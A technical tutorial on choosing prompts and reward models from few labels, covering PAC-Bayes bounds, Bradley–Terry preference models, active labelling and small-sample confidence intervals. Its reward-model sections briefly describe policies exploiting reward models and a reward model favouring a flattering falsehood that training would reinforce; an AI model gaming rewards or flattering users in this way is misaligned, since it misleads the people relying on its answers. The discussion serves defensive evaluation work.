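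Ten assessment labels are too few to confirm an improvement of 5 or 10 percentage points, but they can detect a very bad prompt. A prompt with 80% accuracy gets at least six of ten right 97% of the time, while one with 40% accuracy does so only 17% of the time. If the prompt fails this check and someone revises it, those ten labels have been used for selection, and assessing the revised prompt requires new ones. When a bad prompt would do little harm, or people will check its work after deployment, it is better to skip the assessment and use 30 labels for selection.

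## Bounding the error of a prompt after it has been chosen

Labels set aside for a final assessment can't help with choosing the prompt. The alternative is to score every prompt on all the labelled examples, then add a margin to the winner's error rate that is large enough to allow for it having won partly by luck. This gives an upper bound on the winner's error rate on new examples without requiring extra labels. With few labels, though, the bound is often too high to be useful.

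### A fixed menu of prompts

Suppose someone writes $M$ prompts before seeing any labels, scores them all on the same $k$ examples, and picks the one with the lowest average loss. The gap is the amount by which a prompt's true error exceeds its score. The earlier derivation of selection optimism treated each score's error as normal, but Hoeffding's lemma makes that unnecessary. For any loss between 0 and 1, the exponential of $t$ times a fixed prompt's gap has an expected value of at most $e^{t^2/(8k)}$. The same steps as before then limit the winner's expected gap to $\log M/t+t/(8k)$, and the best choice of $t$ gives

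$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\le\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{2k}}.$$

This is the earlier formula with $\sigma=1/2$, and it holds even when the prompts differ in quality or make correlated errors.

The formula limits the average gap over many repetitions, but someone about to deploy one prompt wants a bound that is very likely to hold this time. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives one in two steps. For a single prompt fixed in advance, the chance that the gap exceeds $s$ is at most $e^{-2ks^2}$. The chance that any of $M$ prompts has such a gap is at most the sum of their separate chances, $Me^{-2ks^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no prompt on the menu has a gap larger than

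$$\sqrt{\frac{\log M+\log(1/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

For 64 prompts, the two formulas give:

| Labels | Bound on the average gap | Bound on the gap with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

A gap of 0.46 is too large to be useful. If the winner gets nine of ten yes/no questions right, adding 0.46 to its 10% error rate gives 56%, which is worse than flipping a coin. Exact binomial probabilities give a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality, but ten right answers out of ten still only show with 95% confidence that the winner's error is below 51%. A prompt with a 51% error rate gets all ten right 0.08% of the time, so with 64 such prompts the chance of at least one perfect score is about 5%.

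### Charging improbable prompts more

The menu bound allows each prompt the same share, $\delta/M$, of the total chance of failure. A PAC-Bayes bound divides that chance according to a prior $\pi$, so prompt $c$ gets the share $\delta\pi(c)$. The shares still add up to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prompt's true error $R(c)$ and score $\hat R(c)$ then satisfy

$$R(c)\le\hat R(c)+\sqrt{\frac{-\log\pi(c)+\log(1/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

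In the bound for each prompt, minus the log of its prior probability replaces $\log M$. The earlier prior gave half its weight to a plain prompt and divided the rest among eleven elaborate variants. With fifty labels and 95% confidence, the margin under that prior is 19 points for the plain prompt and 25 for each variant, compared with 23 for every prompt under equal weights.

This penalty is also the prompt's code length, as in two-part codes, and each bit adds 0.69 to it. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to fine-tuned models that judge whether an AI system's output is safe. They compress the change that fine-tuning makes to the model and penalise its length, plus $\log_2 K$ bits if they chose among $K$ settings. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, they reduced the change to only 80 bits, but by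 their formula fifty labels would still give an error bound of 75% even if the judge made no errors on them.

The more general PAC-Bayes bounds cover a random choice of prompt from a distribution $Q$. Their complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from the prior $\pi$, which is the average of $\log(Q/\pi)$ under $Q$. If 64 prompts have equal prior weight, this term is $\log 8$ when $Q$ is spread evenly over eight of them, half the $\log 64$ for choosing a single prompt.

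As with the earlier codes, nobody may adjust the prior after reading the labels, because they could then give the winner all the weight and avoid any penalty for selecting it. Li and Long simulated this mistake with 64 prompts, each wrong half the time, scored on 64 examples. When they narrowed the list to the winner without adding a penalty, the nominal 95% bound held in only 57% of trials. With 1,024 prompts, it held in one trial out of 4,000. Adding a penalty for the shortlist brought this back to at least 99%. A prior can legitimately draw on unlabelled inputs, other tasks, or some of the labels, as long as those labels don't also count towards the score.

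### A language model as the prior

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can serve as a prior over prompts, which are too numerous to list. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used LLaMA-7B as the prior for CLIP prompts in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*. Their search built a description of each image class one word or word fragment at a time, always keeping the addition that most improved accuracy on the training images.

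The resulting bounds were tight on large data sets. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the bound was 6.3% and the test error was 2.8%. Giving every possible text the same weight would have raised the bound to 12.8%. For handwritten prompts on ImageNet, the bound was 31.9% and the test error was 25.6%.

With only 20 images per class, or 200 in total, the CIFAR-10 bound rose to 63.4%, although the test error was 13.8%. These figures imply a complexity penalty of about 140 nats for the text of the ten descriptions, which is small relative to 50,000 labels but not to 200.

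A tighter bound also doesn't imply a better classifier. Akinwande and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features of the same 200 images. Its test error was 3.8%, but its bound was 259%. Choosing by the bound would have selected the prompts, which made more than three times as many errors.

### Hate-speech prompts with a better prior

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get useful bounds from fewer labels by giving the language model introductory text before it assigned probabilities to prompts. The task was to detect hate speech in online comments with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared three priors: one with no introductory text, an "informative" one with a short handwritten statement of the task, and one with a longer text that they optimised to make successful prompts from an earlier run more probable.

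An automatic prompt optimiser ran for 200 steps, usually minimising the bound instead of the error on the training examples. The bounds hold with 90% probability. The third column gives the numbers of examples implied by the reported values.

| Prompt | Prior | Examples | Charge (nats) | Test error | Bound | Bound adjusted to 160 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Empty | 40 | 39.6 | 0.145 | 1.977 | 0.818 |
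| Handwritten | Informative | 40 | 26.9 | 0.145 | 1.497 | 0.644 |
| Optimised for accuracy | Informative | 80 | 83.3 | 0.141 | 1.630 | 0.953 |
| Optimised for the bound | Empty | 120 | 44.5 | 0.149 | 0.882 | 0.734 |
| Optimised for the bound | Informative | 160 | 17.4 | 0.112 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Optimised for the bound | Optimised | 120 | 28.9 | 0.104 | 0.695 | 0.587 |

The best bound was 0.468, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?". Three others were above 1 and therefore meaningless, although two of them also used the informative prior. They were so high largely because those prompts had been tested on few examples. The optimiser tests promising prompts on more examples, so the number ranged from 40 to 160 for the prompts in the table. To show the prior's effect more fairly, the adjusted column recalculates each bound as if the prompt had kept the same error rate on 160 examples. The effect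 is still substantial, with the informative prior lowering the adjusted bound for the same handwritten question from 0.818 to 0.644.

The exact values need some caution. The formula printed in the paper gives 0.61 for the best prompt, and gives 0.468 only if its last term is halved. A tighter version of the PAC-Bayes bound gives 0.37, so 0.468 would still be a safe upper limit if the sample size had been fixed in advance. But prompts that did well got more examples, and the standard formula doesn't allow for that. Allowing for a few possible sizes would add only a nat or two to the bound's complexity term. For the optimised prior, the bound is valid only if the earlier run used different labels.

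Minimising the bound may also have produced better prompts. The two prompts found this way with non-empty priors had test errors of 11.2% and 10.4%, compared with 14.1% for the prompt optimised for accuracy. However, Madras and colleagues note that the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap.

Even the best of these bounds is far from the true error. Suppose someone with 160 labels used 80 to choose a prompt and 80 to test it, and the prompt made ten errors on the test. The exact binomial bound on its error, also with 90% confidence, would be 19%.

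### Counting everything the labels influenced

A fixed menu is a simple case. In practice, people also make shortlists, revise prompts after seeing scores, and choose which examples to report. Li and Long extend the menu bound to such procedures as follows:

1. Record every choice that depended on the labels in a transcript, including shortlists, edits, the final prompt and the examples that count towards its score.
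2. Imagine scoring the prompt in that transcript on an independent copy of the data, meaning new examples from the same source. The copy played no part in the choice, so the score equals the true error on average, with a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt k)$.
3. Measure how strongly the real transcript depends on the real data. This is the selection capacity, $\kappa$. For the average gap, it is the mutual information between transcript and data. A guarantee for a single run requires a stricter measure called maximal leakage.
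4. Put $\kappa$ in place of $\log M$ in the menu bound.

If the labels had no influence on the choice, $\kappa$ is zero. Choosing from a fixed menu of $M$ options adds at most $\log M$ to $\kappa$, and the contributions of successive rounds add up. Reformatting the prompt adds nothing, and neither does scoring it on fresh labels. In Li and Long's main example, there are four instruction templates, four ways of retrieving solved examples and four layouts. Choosing one of each adds at most $3\log4=\log64=4.16$ nats, whether the three choices are made together or one after another.

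This accounting shows why the output of a prompt optimiser is hard to certify. Suppose each round keeps four of sixteen prompts and passes on no other information about the labels. There are 1,820 ways to choose the four, so each round can reveal up to 7.5 nats about the labels. After five rounds with 30 labels, the bound on the average gap is 79 points. A rewriting model that reads the labelled examples can use far more information than these selections reveal.

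### Choosing at random among good prompts

Committing to the winner costs the full $\log M$ even if several prompts have almost the same score. Li and Long's selector, called SCAR (stability-constrained adaptive randomization), instead gives each prompt the weight

$$Q(c)\propto\pi(c)\,e^{-\lambda\hat R(c)}$$

and draws a new prompt from these weights for every query. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average true error over the draws is at most

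$$\sum_c Q(c)\hat R(c)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8k}.$$

SCAR's weights minimize this bound for a given $\lambda$. The user must fix $\lambda$ in advance, and Li and Long recommend $\sqrt{8k(\log M+\log(1/\delta))}$. With 64 prompts, 64 labels and $\delta=0.05$, $\lambda$ is about 60. A prompt with one more error than the best prompt then gets 39% of the best prompt's weight, and one with five more errors gets less than 1%.

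In the experiments with 64 labels, the complexity term in the bound was 1.2 to 1.3 nats for the random choice, compared with 4.16 for a single prompt. A uniform choice among 17 or 18 of the 64 prompts would give about the same value as the random choice. The random choice's average error on new queries was within one percentage point of the winning prompt's.

Another version of SCAR also penalises prompts whose losses vary a lot between examples. Li and Long tested it on simulated prompts. Some had a loss near 0.30 on every example, and others were either right or wrong on each example, with an error rate of about 45%. With 32 labels, choosing the prompt with the lowest measured loss picked one of the right-or-wrong prompts 97% of the time, while this version of SCAR did so 0.9% of the time. The penalty is mainly useful for graded scores, because with right-or-wrong scoring the error rate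 already determines the variance.

### The Banking77 trials

Li and Long tested their bounds on the bank-query task Banking77 with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini. They ran 24,000 trials, choosing among 2 to 64 prompts with 16 to 256 labelled examples. The winner's gap never exceeded its 95% bound. A bound that failed exactly 5% of the time would have failed about 1,200 times, so this one is very conservative here. With up to 128 labelled examples, the bounds were three to eight times as large as the measured gaps.

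They then asked how many labels it takes to guarantee an improvement over zero-shot prompts, which contain no solved examples. Qwen's zero-shot error was 37.3% and GPT-4.1-mini's was 28.2%. The table gives the percentage of label sets for which the 95% bound was below the model's zero-shot error.

| Labels | Qwen, SCAR | Qwen, best of 64 | GPT-4.1-mini, SCAR | GPT-4.1-mini, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
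| 16 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 66% | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| 64 | 99.7% | 96% | 41% | 5% |
| 128 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 89% |

SCAR therefore needed 64 labels with Qwen and 128 with GPT-4.1-mini to give this guarantee almost every time. However, the solved examples in the prompts came from a separate collection of 2,000 labelled queries, so this is not a true few-shot setting. The comparison with zero-shot prompts also provides little evidence about selection, because even the worst of the 64 prompts had slightly lower error than the zero-shot average (36.6% for Qwen and 27.7% for GPT-4.1-mini).

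### A guarantee or a fresh test

The next table compares 95% confidence bounds on the error of the prompt chosen for Qwen. The first two bounds are averages from the experiments. The others are rough calculations with exact binomial probabilities, assuming that the chosen prompt makes five or six errors on 64 selection labels and has a true error of 11% or 12%.

| Method | Total labels | Bound on the error |
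|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, menu bound | 64 | 32% |
| SCAR | 64 | 29% |
| Best of 64, exact binomial version of the menu bound | 64 | about 25% |
| Choose on 32 labels, test on the other 32 | 64 | about 25% |
| Choose on 64 labels, test on 64 fresh ones | 128 | about 20% |

A fresh set of the same size gives a clearly better bound but doubles the number of labels. With 64 labels in total, reusing them and splitting them give about equally good bounds, provided that both methods use exact probabilities. The exact version of the menu bound is also better than SCAR, whose formula relies on Hoeffding's lemma.

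Using the same labels to choose a prompt and bound its error is more attractive when the menu is shorter. Suppose someone has 40 labels and six prompts written in advance. If they choose on all 40 and the winner makes four errors, the exact menu bound is 27%. If they choose on 20 and the winner makes two errors on the other 20, the bound is 28%. The bounds are nearly the same, but the first procedure has twice as many labels for choosing. Its bound also covers all six prompts, so the user can look at the scores and pick a cheaper or clearer prompt than the winner, and the guarantee still holds.

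The case for reusing labels is stronger when a model also has to learn from them. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) compared reusing labels with splitting them on simulated classification tasks with 30 or 60 labels, tuning each learner to make its bound as tight as possible. The tightest bound came from training on 40% of the labels and testing on the rest with exact binomial probabilities, but the resulting classifier had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes one, which learned from all the labels. A frozen prompt loses less from a split, because the labels only help to choose it.

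Lamb and colleagues made a similar comparison for their safety judges on data sets of 792 and 1,344 examples. When they held out very few examples, their PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter by up to 27 points. Once they held out about 10% of each data set, or roughly 80 and 130 examples respectively, the ordinary held-out bounds were tighter.

A held-out test is also simpler to get right. It doesn't matter how many prompts someone tried, how an optimiser wrote them or whether anyone kept a record, as long as the test labels weren't used to write or choose the prompts. For a short list of prompts written in advance, the exact menu bound is a good way to use every label both to choose a prompt and to bound its error. After an automatic search, it is better to hold some labels out. Neither approach protects against a change in the kind of inputs the prompt receives.

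## Choosing a reward model from a few preference labels

People often use reward models to change another model's outputs, so a change in the kind of inputs the reward model scores is hard to avoid. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In policy training, developers repeatedly adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

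The labels are usually preference pairs. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is easier than grading each answer on a scale. The standard measure of a reward model is its agreement with people, which is the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the person's choice higher, where random guessing would average 50%.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

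$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Rewards of 2.0 and 0.9 give a 75% probability that the person prefers the first answer. Training minimises the log loss, which is 0.29 for this pair if the person prefers the first answer and 1.39 if they prefer the second. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probability or the loss.

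The formula assumes that preferences are consistent. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three preferences.

### Why a small lead takes 780 pairs

Suppose reward model A agrees with people on 75% of pairs and B on 70%, and exactly one of them is right on 25% of pairs. Then only A is right on 15% and only B on 10%. If each pair is scored +1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is, and 0 otherwise, the scores have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of $0.25-0.05^2=0.2475$. A's lead, measured on $n$ pairs, therefore has a standard error of $0.4975/\sqrt n$.

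To detect the lead with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true lead has to be about $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors. This gives

$$n=\left(\frac{2.80\times0.4975}{0.05}\right)^2\approx780.$$

Testing each model on its own set of pairs would take about 1,250 pairs per model. If the models still disagreed on 25% of pairs, detecting a true lead of 10 points would take about 190 pairs, and a lead of 20 points about 40. If hurried annotators reverse 10% of the labels at random, the 5-point lead shrinks to 4 points and the number of pairs needed rises to about 1,220.

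With 20 pairs, A scores higher 59% of the time, B scores higher 25% of the time, and they tie 16% of the time. On average, the models disagree on only five of the 20 pairs, and the other fifteen carry no information about which is better. The table shows the posterior probability that A is better for three possible splits of those five pairs. The prior is on the probability that A is right when the two disagree. A Beta(10,10) prior puts about two-thirds of its weight on a true lead of less than 5.5 points for either model.

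| Only A right / only B right | Uniform prior | Beta(10,10) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 2 | 66% | 58% |
| 4 / 1 | 89% | 73% |
| 5 / 0 | 98% | 85% |

The first row shows the typical result, which is hardly better than a guess. Even the last row has a two-sided p-value of 0.06. Twenty pairs are more useful for rejecting a reward model that doesn't work at all. A model with 75% agreement has a 90% chance of getting at least 13 of 20 right, while one that picks at random has a 13% chance.

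### Labelling only the disagreements

Ready-made reward models can score unlabelled pairs with little compute. A pair on which A and B prefer the same answer can't affect the comparison, so it doesn't need a label. Running both models on 780 unlabelled pairs and labelling only the roughly 195 on which they disagree gives the same test with a quarter of the labels.

Twenty labels are also more informative if they are all on pairs where the models disagree. A then comes out ahead 76% of the time and B 13% of the time. A's lead over all pairs is still easy to estimate. If A is right on 12 of the 20 and the models disagree on 25% of all pairs, A's estimated lead is $(12-8)/20\times25=5$ points.

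*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) develops a related idea for larger pools of ready-made classifiers, and reports finding the best one with far fewer human labels than earlier methods needed. However, labels on disagreements reveal little about how often either model agrees with people overall. Two reward models that both favour long answers will make the same mistakes, which won't appear among their disagreements, so it is sensible to label a few randomly chosen pairs as well.

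### What agreement predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

For best-of-N sampling, benchmark accuracy was a good guide. When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers on seven other tasks, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results. But those models ranged from poor to excellent, and a shortlist of good ones varies much less. If the relationship is linear with the same scatter throughout, a shortlist with a third of the spread in benchmark scores would have a correlation of only about 0.5.

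More accurate reward models improved policy training only up to a point. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preference pairs. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models had either started from a different base model than the policy or learned from prompts other than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good policy training. They advise using a top reward model's recipe to train a reward model from one's own base model, instead of using the top model itself.

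A reward model can agree with most preference labels and still choose the worst answer. For example, a model might rank 15 of 16 answers to a prompt perfectly but put the worst one, a flattering falsehood, at the top. It would be wrong only on the 15 pairs that include this answer and right on the other 105, for 87.5% agreement, but best-of-16 sampling would pick the worst answer every time. Policy training makes this worse, because it teaches the policy to write more such answers. Preference labels for a best-of-N system should therefore include pairs in which one answer is the candidate reward model's own top choice.

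### Benchmarks and labels from the target task

A broad benchmark measures average quality across many tasks with fairly little noise, while twenty labels from the target task measure quality on that task directly but with a great deal of noise. The top-scoring model can easily differ between the two. In the RewardBench 2 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 84.1 against 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini led on mathematics by 89.8 to 77.6.

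One way to combine the benchmark results with the target labels is to treat the benchmark as a prior. Suppose that, based on the benchmark, we expect A to lead B by 5 points on the target task, with a standard deviation of 6 points because tasks differ. On twenty labelled pairs from the target task, B leads by 10 points, with a standard error of 11. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance leaves A ahead by 1.6 points, with a 62% chance of being better. The target pairs would get as much weight as the prior if there were about 70 of them. The standard deviation of 6 points is an assumption, and it should be larger for a task unlike anything in the benchmark.

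Benchmarks can also help people choose which language model to build a reward model from. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to 10 billion parameters and tested them on the original RewardBench. The best alternative beat the usual choice, a Llama 3 model of similar size, by 3% to 14%.

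They then asked whether existing benchmark results could have predicted the best reward models. Several of the 33 benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with reward-model quality, but the top five or ten models on a single benchmark often left out many of the five or ten best reward models. A regression combining two coding benchmarks, a safety benchmark, an instruction-following benchmark and the number of parameters improved the overlap between the predicted and true top models by 18% on average, which is at most one or two models in a list of five or ten.

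This gain is probably overestimated. Ahrabian and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to choose among 60 settings for the regression, but then fitted it to all 40 models and apparently measured the overlap on the same 40. Predicting each model from a regression fitted without it, or better, without its whole family, would have been a fairer test. The method is still attractive for drawing up a shortlist because it needs no preference labels from the target task.

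### Validation, cross-validation or a Bayesian reward model

Plain validation on all the labelled pairs is enough to choose among ready-made reward models. Cross-validation, prequential description length and marginal likelihood all reduce to the same sum of log losses here, as they do for frozen prompts.

Cross-validation is useful when the few labels also train the reward model. Training takes little compute if a frozen language model turns each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers) and only a small layer is trained to convert the embedding into a score. All pairs from the same prompt should go into the same fold. Five answers to one prompt make ten pairs, and a random split would put the same answers in both training and validation. Because the pairs share answers, twenty prompts with ten pairs each are much closer to 20 independent labels than to 200. Description length suits a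 reward model that will be retrained and used while labels are still arriving.

A Bayesian reward model or an ensemble is worth using when later decisions should depend on how uncertain each score is. Suppose one answer has a reward of 3.0 with an uncertainty of 1.5, and another has 2.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 1.5 and 2.2, so best-of-N sampling would choose the second. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) uses penalties of this kind to stop a policy from exploiting rewards that are high only because the answer is unlike the reward model's training data. It estimates the uncertainty by applying Laplace's method to the small set of weights that fine-tuning adds. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies Laplace's method only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters.

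This uncertainty comes from having few labels. More labels reduce it, but they don't reduce the randomness in people's choices. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model with a separate random variable for each of these two sources of uncertainty.

An ensemble consists of several reward models, or several small layers on one frozen model, with their average used as the reward and their spread as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with Bayesian methods on accuracy and calibration. It finds that the size of the language model and the starting point for training mattered most, and suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling. Someone with few labels should probably choose the base model before deciding which kind of uncertainty to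 compute.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, use the labels without any retraining. Their reward model reads a few preference pairs as examples and then judges a new pair, returning a Beta distribution over the probability that people prefer the first answer. During training, a penalty keeps this distribution close to a uniform prior, and the penalty weakens as the number of examples $N$ grows. At one of the penalty strengths they tried, the ideal predicted probability for a training pair is

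$$\frac{N+1}{N+2}.$$

This equals the posterior mean for a prompt that has answered all $N$ questions correctly. Confidence can reach 67% with one example and 94% with sixteen.

With more examples, accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8%. The model had first learned from a large public collection of preferences, so it had a prior from other tasks. This setup is closer to multi-distribution few-shot learning than to true few-shot learning.

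RewardUQ compares ways of estimating uncertainty, and Malik and colleagues compare reward models. Neither compares cross-validation, description length and marginal likelihood on the same small set of preference pairs. Until someone does, the arguments for each method have to be based on how the reward model will learn and be used.

### Choosing which pairs to label

When people label pairs one batch at a time, the current reward model can suggest which to label next. For a linear reward on embeddings, the information a pair adds about the weights is

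$$p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\mathsf T},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two answers' embeddings and $p$ is the predicted probability that people prefer the first. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 when one answer is a 90% favourite. The other factor is large when the answers differ in many respects. D-optimal design picks the batch whose summed information matrix has the largest determinant. The inverse of that matrix approximates the posterior covariance in Laplace's method, so this choice shrinks the Bayesian uncertainty about the weights as much as possible.

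*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight selection strategies using three language models, two datasets and batches of 125 to 1,000 pairs. D-optimal design and a version that also takes earlier labels into account performed best, were the most stable, and did better with small batches. But the labels came from another reward model, so they lacked the inconsistencies that arise when human annotators get tired or change their minds.

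Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that reducing uncertainty everywhere is wasteful. Suppose the estimated difference in reward is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair, 0.2 ± 0.8 for a second and 0.1 ± 0.15 for a third. Labelling the pair with the widest interval would select the first, although its interval lies entirely above zero, so the order is already clear. Labelling the pair with the smallest estimated difference would select the third, which has little uncertainty left to remove. Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error, giving −0.5, 0.6 and 0.05, and selects the second pair because its result is the largest.

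The rule consistently had higher accuracy than five rivals when tested in batches of 50 pairs on Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. D-optimal design started well but improved slowly, and labelling the closest contests caught up after a slow start. When the trained reward models chose the best of eight answers, two other reward models rated the new rule's choices above those of every rival, though some of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

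Randomly choosing which pairs to label is a strong baseline. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random selection with a two-stage active strategy based on model uncertainty and reward differences. Both had the same label budget, and the preference pairs trained the policy directly. Active selection had no dependable advantage, possibly because a modern model's own answers are already varied enough for a random sample to be informative. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the active version did so badly on two of twelve simulated control tasks that its average looked worse than that of random labelling. Those labels were synthetic, and the method's developers suspect that labels from many different people are harder to learn from.

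The strategies also rely on the current reward model, which is least reliable when labels are fewest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that nobody has fully studied how good the strategies' local approximations are for deep networks. With a budget of 50 pairs, choosing the first 20 or so at random is a reasonable safeguard that also provides an unbiased sample for checking agreement.

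### What "few-shot" reward models use

In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) trained what they call a few-shot reward model on 3,000 preference pairs. That is few compared with the 80,000 in the collection they drew on, but far more than most people with scarce labels have. For each labelled pair, a language model writes several judgements with reasoning. Those that pick the right answer are accepted and the rest are rejected. The method then pairs every accepted judgement with every rejected one for training, so two accepted and three rejected judgements make six training pairs, all of which depend on a single human label. It also sorts judgements into strong and weak ones by how probable their wording is under the model, and gives more weight to training pairs with a bigger contrast.

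On 500 medical pairs, GFRIEND agreed with the labels 83% of the time, compared with 68% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on as much data. That gap is far too large to be due to chance in the test pairs, but the method may not explain all of it. The Bradley–Terry model may have been badly trained, since it scored 44% and 47% on two general benchmarks, worse than random guessing. Removing either of GFRIEND's two main parts also cut its accuracy from 84% to between 66% and 68%, so neither part helped without the other.

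Zhao and colleagues say they chose four levels of judgement after validation in their experiments, but they don't describe a separate set of labels for that validation. If they used the 500 test pairs, the 83% is somewhat inflated because the same pairs were used to choose the number of levels and to measure the result.

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, tested a case closer to real scarcity. They trained a small network to slightly alter the embeddings of preferred and rejected answers, and used the results as extra training pairs. With 100 real pairs, answers chosen by best-of-16 sampling had an average reward of 0.93 when the extra pairs were added and 0.68 without them. These scores came from another reward model, so they measure agreement with that model and not directly with people. They also used this kind of score to compare settings. With 1,000 real pairs, the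 right amount of noise gave 1.96, while too little gave 1.63 and too much gave 1.51. Someone with only 100 labels would not have such a score to help them choose the amount of noise.

Methods for active labelling can also rely on labels that go uncounted. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chose its reward-model training settings by performance on RewardBench 2, so a count of the preference labels it collected leaves out the benchmark's 1,865 labelled prompts.

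A strong ready-made model is worth trying as the judge before using such a method. In the medical test, GPT-4o scored 81% without training on any of the 3,000 pairs, and 500 test pairs are too few to distinguish that from GFRIEND's 83%.

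## Comparing AI systems on a few dozen labelled questions

Suppose an AI system answers all ten questions in a small test correctly. The usual 95% error bar comes from the normal approximation,

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the share of right answers. For a perfect score its width is zero, as if ten questions had proved that the system never makes mistakes. Yet a system with a true accuracy of 95% gets ten out of ten 60% of the time.

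A uniform prior gives a more sensible interval. After ten right answers out of ten, the probability that the true accuracy is below $x$ is $x^{11}$. Setting this probability to 2.5% and 97.5% gives the ends of a 95% interval, about 72% and 99.8%. The Wilson interval, which needs no prior and works for small samples, runs from 72% to 100%.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal approximation by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of confidence interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

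For ten questions, an exact calculation with the same set-up shows that the intervals contain the truth 77% of the time. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from scores of 0 and 10, which occur in two-elevenths of these tests and give zero-width intervals. For the other scores, the intervals contain the truth 94% of the time. The normal approximation is therefore least reliable for systems that get almost everything right or almost everything wrong.

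The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers many times, also gave intervals that were too narrow. It can't help with a perfect score, because resampling ten right answers always produces ten right answers.

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the correct coverage at every size, the Bayesian ones partly because the simulation drew accuracies from the same uniform distribution that they assume. The Bayesian intervals can still fail for a particular system. For example, a system with 99.9% accuracy gets ten out of ten 99% of the time, and the interval then ends just below 99.9%. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated systems that were mostly good or mostly bad, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the normal ones. For a single score, the Wilson interval is an easy default.

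The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage in more complicated tests. A reading test may have twenty questions, four on each of five passages. If answers about the same passage have a correlation of one half, the twenty questions provide only about as much information as eight independent ones. In the simulations of such tests, only a Bayesian model that included the passages had the right coverage across sample sizes. Bayesian intervals for the difference in accuracy were also the most reliable when two systems answered the same small set of questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the statistics tool evalstats, uses frequentist intervals but acknowledges that Bayesian methods are attractive for small studies.

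### Sharing information between topics

Small tests often cover several topics with only a handful of questions each. A hierarchical model assumes that a system's accuracies on these topics come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution and the accuracies together. This method, called partial pooling, moves extreme scores towards the average. Data from the other topics most affect the estimates for topics with few questions.

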